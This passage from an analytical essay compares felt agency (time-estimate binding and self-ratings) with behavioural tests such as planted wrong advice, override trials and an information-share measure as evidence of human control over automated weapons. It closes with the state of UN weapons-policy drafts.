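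An earlier experiment by Didion and colleagues, with 35 people in the analysis, also found no effect of choosing the direction on interval estimates. They conclude that people in both experiments felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome. That conclusion is uncertain because they may have made the correction with one regression for all trials. If so, the remaining errors would average about zero by construction, and a negative error for one interval would show only that people judged it shorter than the other. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between chosen and random directions.

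The comparison between full control over the direction and none matters most for a test of control. Binding did not distinguish the two, but participants' answers to a single question did. The question was easy, however, because participants knew which key they had pressed and what it did. Ratings have been misleading mainly when the machine's contribution was hidden or served the person's own goal.

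### Comparing designs, monitoring operators and certifying decisions

A measure can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. An engineer may want to compare two designs, a supervisor may want to monitor an operator during a shift, and an investigator may want to certify that somebody controlled a particular decision. In each case, a false alarm means that a person had control but didn't feel it, and a miss means that a person felt control without having it. Earlier findings, and one prediction from Wegner's theory, give examples of both:

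| Use | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing designs | Ratings fell in the flight simulator when software took over the scroll wheel, although operators still engaged every command | Drivers felt fully in control of their speed while a hidden system braked for them |
| Monitoring an operator | Junior cadets and privates showed little sign of agency in their time estimates even when they chose freely | Students felt in control of a virtual hand that played a prerecorded animation |
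| Certifying a decision | On Wegner's theory, people who programmed a system days earlier may feel little when it acts | People claimed finger taps that a muscle stimulator had triggered early |

Comparing designs is the least demanding use of felt agency, because it needs only a difference between group averages. Testing more people reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so a car that hides its interventions may still score better than one that shows them. Felt agency would therefore be most useful for choosing between designs that have already given operators equal actual control in other tests.

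Monitoring a person's control requires a score that changes with that control and little else. Learning, fatigue and drugs can alter time estimates, and a flash at the moment of the keypress can alter ratings. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* discusses a proxy for one component of the sense of agency, which might let a robot monitor and maintain it in real time. This makes sense for an assistive robot, since its users sometimes prefer more control to better performance. But a weapon operator's supervisor needs to know whether the operator could stop an attack, and maintaining the operator's feeling of agency wouldn't ensure that they could.

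Certifying that a person controlled a particular decision is the most demanding use of a measure of felt agency, because an investigator has at most one score for that decision and cannot average out the noise.

### How often a cut-off score would be wrong

Suppose that scores with and without control follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages differ by *d* standard deviations. If both kinds of decision are equally common, the best single cut-off lies halfway between the averages, and

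share classified correctly = Φ(*d*/2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The cut-off classifies 60 per cent of decisions correctly at *d* = 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium difference, and 69 per cent at *d* = 1. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right.

Uncontrolled decisions may be fairly rare, which would make alarms less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 decisions were uncontrolled, a test that was right 69 per cent of the time for both controlled and uncontrolled decisions would flag 69 of the uncontrolled ones and 279 of the 900 controlled ones. Only about one in five of its 348 alarms would be correct. The test would also clear 31 uncontrolled decisions, so nearly 5 per cent of the decisions it cleared would be uncontrolled, compared with 10 per cent of all decisions.

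These figures are illustrative, and so are the ones below, which use the same midpoint cut-off:

| Separation (*d*) | Correct for each kind of decision | Alarms that are right if 10% of decisions are uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 61% |

A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. At *d* = 1, a cut-off that raised false alarms on 5 per cent of controlled decisions would be correct in about 37 per cent of its alarms, but would miss 74 per cent of uncontrolled decisions.

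The *d* in these calculations isn't the effect size that most binding studies report. Wiesing and Zimmermann's largest effect, 1.06, compares each person with themselves, so stable differences between people drop out. A common pass mark has to cope with those differences. Given the correlation of about 0.84 between their two conditions,

*d* for a common pass mark = 1.06 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)) ≈ 0.60

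A single cut-off would thus classify about 62 per cent of the participants' scores correctly. This figure applies to scores averaged over many trials, in an experiment where people either moved or kept still.

Supervisors could improve the test by comparing operators with their own baselines. Given two scores from the same person in that experiment, one from each condition, someone who guessed that the shorter estimate came from acting would be right about 86 per cent of the time. But a supervisor doesn't know in advance that exactly one of two scores comes from a loss of control. Baselines would also have to stay stable over months, and binding scores are already unreliable within a single session.

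### Measuring an operator at work

More trials would make a score more precise, and laboratory studies often collect about 80 estimates per condition, but operators may make far fewer serious decisions than that in a year. An average over many routine decisions might not reflect how much agency an operator felt in a decision that killed someone.

Collecting estimates also interrupts the work. The method needs a distinct action followed quickly by a distinct effect, but a weapon may take minutes to reach its target. A supervisor who lets an automated attack continue may not press anything, though this could be the most important decision of the day. Engineers could add a tone half a second after a keypress, as the radar experiment did, but they would then be measuring the link between the key and the tone.

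Operators could also cheat. Time estimates seem harder to fake than ratings because their purpose isn't obvious, but this advantage would disappear once operators learned that shorter answers help them pass. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, notes that recent work has questioned whether implicit measures, such as time estimates, predict outcomes for users, and uses a six-item questionnaire instead.

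Manufacturers would also have an incentive to design for the feeling of agency. They could show a flash at each keypress, hide the machine's corrections, or announce its actions too late for anyone to stop them. Each of these might raise the agency score without giving the operator any more control, and a manufacturer might do all of them in good faith, to keep operators engaged.

Using felt agency as the test could harm operators, because people who feel responsible are more likely to accept blame, including for outcomes they couldn't have prevented. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. If a system passed on felt agency alone, its maker could point to the operator's own admission of responsibility, even though the operator had none of the control that would justify it.

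### Testing actual control

An evaluator can test actual control by changing something and observing whether the outcome changes. This test fits the tracking condition much better than felt agency does, because tracking concerns what the system would do if the reasons or facts were different.

One such test plants wrong advice in a simulation and counts how often operators reject it. The evaluator must also count how often they reject good advice, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score:

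discrimination = share of wrong advice rejected − share of right advice rejected

An operator who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong advice and 10 per cent of the right advice scores 70 percentage points, the difference between the two rates, while one who rejects 80 per cent of both scores zero. The radar experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not measure this difference. The drone simulation with random advice came closer to such a test, but its participants had only an ambiguous image to check the machine's advice against.

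Testing operators with planted errors also takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an operator rejects at least 95 per cent of wrong advice, an evaluator would need 59 rejections in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Operators may also be more alert in a simulation full of errors than on a quiet night shift when the machine has been right for months. The evaluator could make errors rarer, but the test would then take longer.

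An override test gives the operator a reason to stop or redirect the machine after it has started, and records whether the change takes effect in time. The muscle-stimulation study used red and green lights this way, which showed that the device moved people regardless of what they decided. For a weapon, the evaluator could move simulated civilians into the target area at different moments to find how late an operator can still prevent the strike. A failure might come from a slow operator, a poor display or a machine that does not respond to the command. All three reduce actual control, and the recordings should help to distinguish them.

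A third approach measures how much people's choices add to what the machine has already determined. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) introduces such a measure and applies it to decisions about autonomous weapons. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers it as a way to quantify meaningful human control, on the ground that such control requires some causal responsibility. For a person who receives advice and then acts,

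human share = *H*(action | advice) / *H*(action)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The numerator is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains after we know the advice. If people always follow the advice, no uncertainty remains, so their share is zero. Their share is 100 per cent if their actions are statistically independent of the advice.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared this measure with how much people thought they had contributed. Sixty participants sorted items into intact and defective ones, using their own imperfect information and a classifier's output. Half had better information than the rest, and everyone worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate classifier. Afterwards they answered questions about how much they had relied on the classifier, which gave a rating of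 their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Person's information | Classifier | Share for an ideal user | Measured share | Rated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poorer | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Better | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Better | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The ratings put the four situations in the same order as the measured shares. This is good evidence for a weaker form of the proposal, since people's judgements of their contribution can follow their actual contribution. But participants seem to have reached those judgements largely by inference. The measured share mediated only about a third of the effect on ratings, and participants' opinion of the classifier mattered more. They also rated another person's responsibility in the same situation much as they rated their own. People who infer their role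 from how good a machine seems will probably misjudge that role when the machine seems better or worse than it is.

The measured share is also a flawed test of control, because an operator who ignored the classifier's advice and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. Participants with poorer information contributed 46 per cent with the more accurate classifier, nearly four times an ideal user's share, and Douer and Meyer found that they would have done better by following its advice.

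The measure can also be too low for a competent operator. Suppose an operator and a machine examine the same targets independently, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and half the targets are hostile. They will agree on about 90 per cent of targets, and the operator's share will be about 45 per cent, even if the operator never looks at the machine's answers. Planting errors in the machine's advice avoids this problem because it helps distinguish operators who follow the advice from those who reach the same answers independently.

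None of these tests can certify that a past decision was under human control, because nobody can rerun the decision with different advice. An investigator can still establish what the display showed, how long the operator had to decide, which alternatives were available, and how the operator had performed in tests under similar conditions.

### Using both kinds of test

Tiebosch could accept most of these objections and reply that nobody has to rely on felt agency alone. An evaluator could test operators' behaviour to establish how much control they have, then ask how much they think they have. Comparing the two results would be more informative than either alone. Operators who feel in control but miss planted errors may need a display that shows the machine's contribution more clearly. Those who catch the errors but feel that the machine is in charge may be slow to intervene when they need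 to, or quick to deny responsibility for the result.

Ratings suit this purpose better than binding, since they distinguished chosen from random directions in the ghost game. Didion and colleagues similarly argue that designers should prompt people to reflect on their responsibility instead of relying on a pre-reflective feeling. Some operators, however, will have only seconds to reflect.

Another possible reply is that simulated tests are artificial, and measuring felt agency during real operations might reveal a loss of control that they miss. Researchers could test this by collecting agency ratings and time estimates in a long simulation with rare planted errors, then checking whether these measures predict who will catch the next error better than each operator's past record does. If they did, supervisors would have a reason to collect them, even if researchers still disagreed about what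 binding measures.

### What weapons policy asks for

No international treaty sets a test of human control over autonomous weapons. The closest thing to a shared standard is the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. It asks states to make sure people understand what a weapon can and can't do, by testing it, including in realistic simulations, and by training operators and their chain of command. Those provisions include no measure of what operators feel. A realistic simulation could easily include planted errors and override tests.

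In a working paper on a later draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported specific measures for human judgement and control as practical guidance, along with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was more sceptical about testing, arguing that more complex systems couldn't be reliably tested in the way the draft described. It also called automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines, a threat to meaningful human control.

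The group finished its work in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), its final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect designers to build systems whose behaviour people can understand and answer for, so on their account these omissions remove much of what would make control possible.

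It is unclear whether any national directive or test manual scores operators on felt agency. Governments will have more time to decide what evidence of control to require. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a review conference in November gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.
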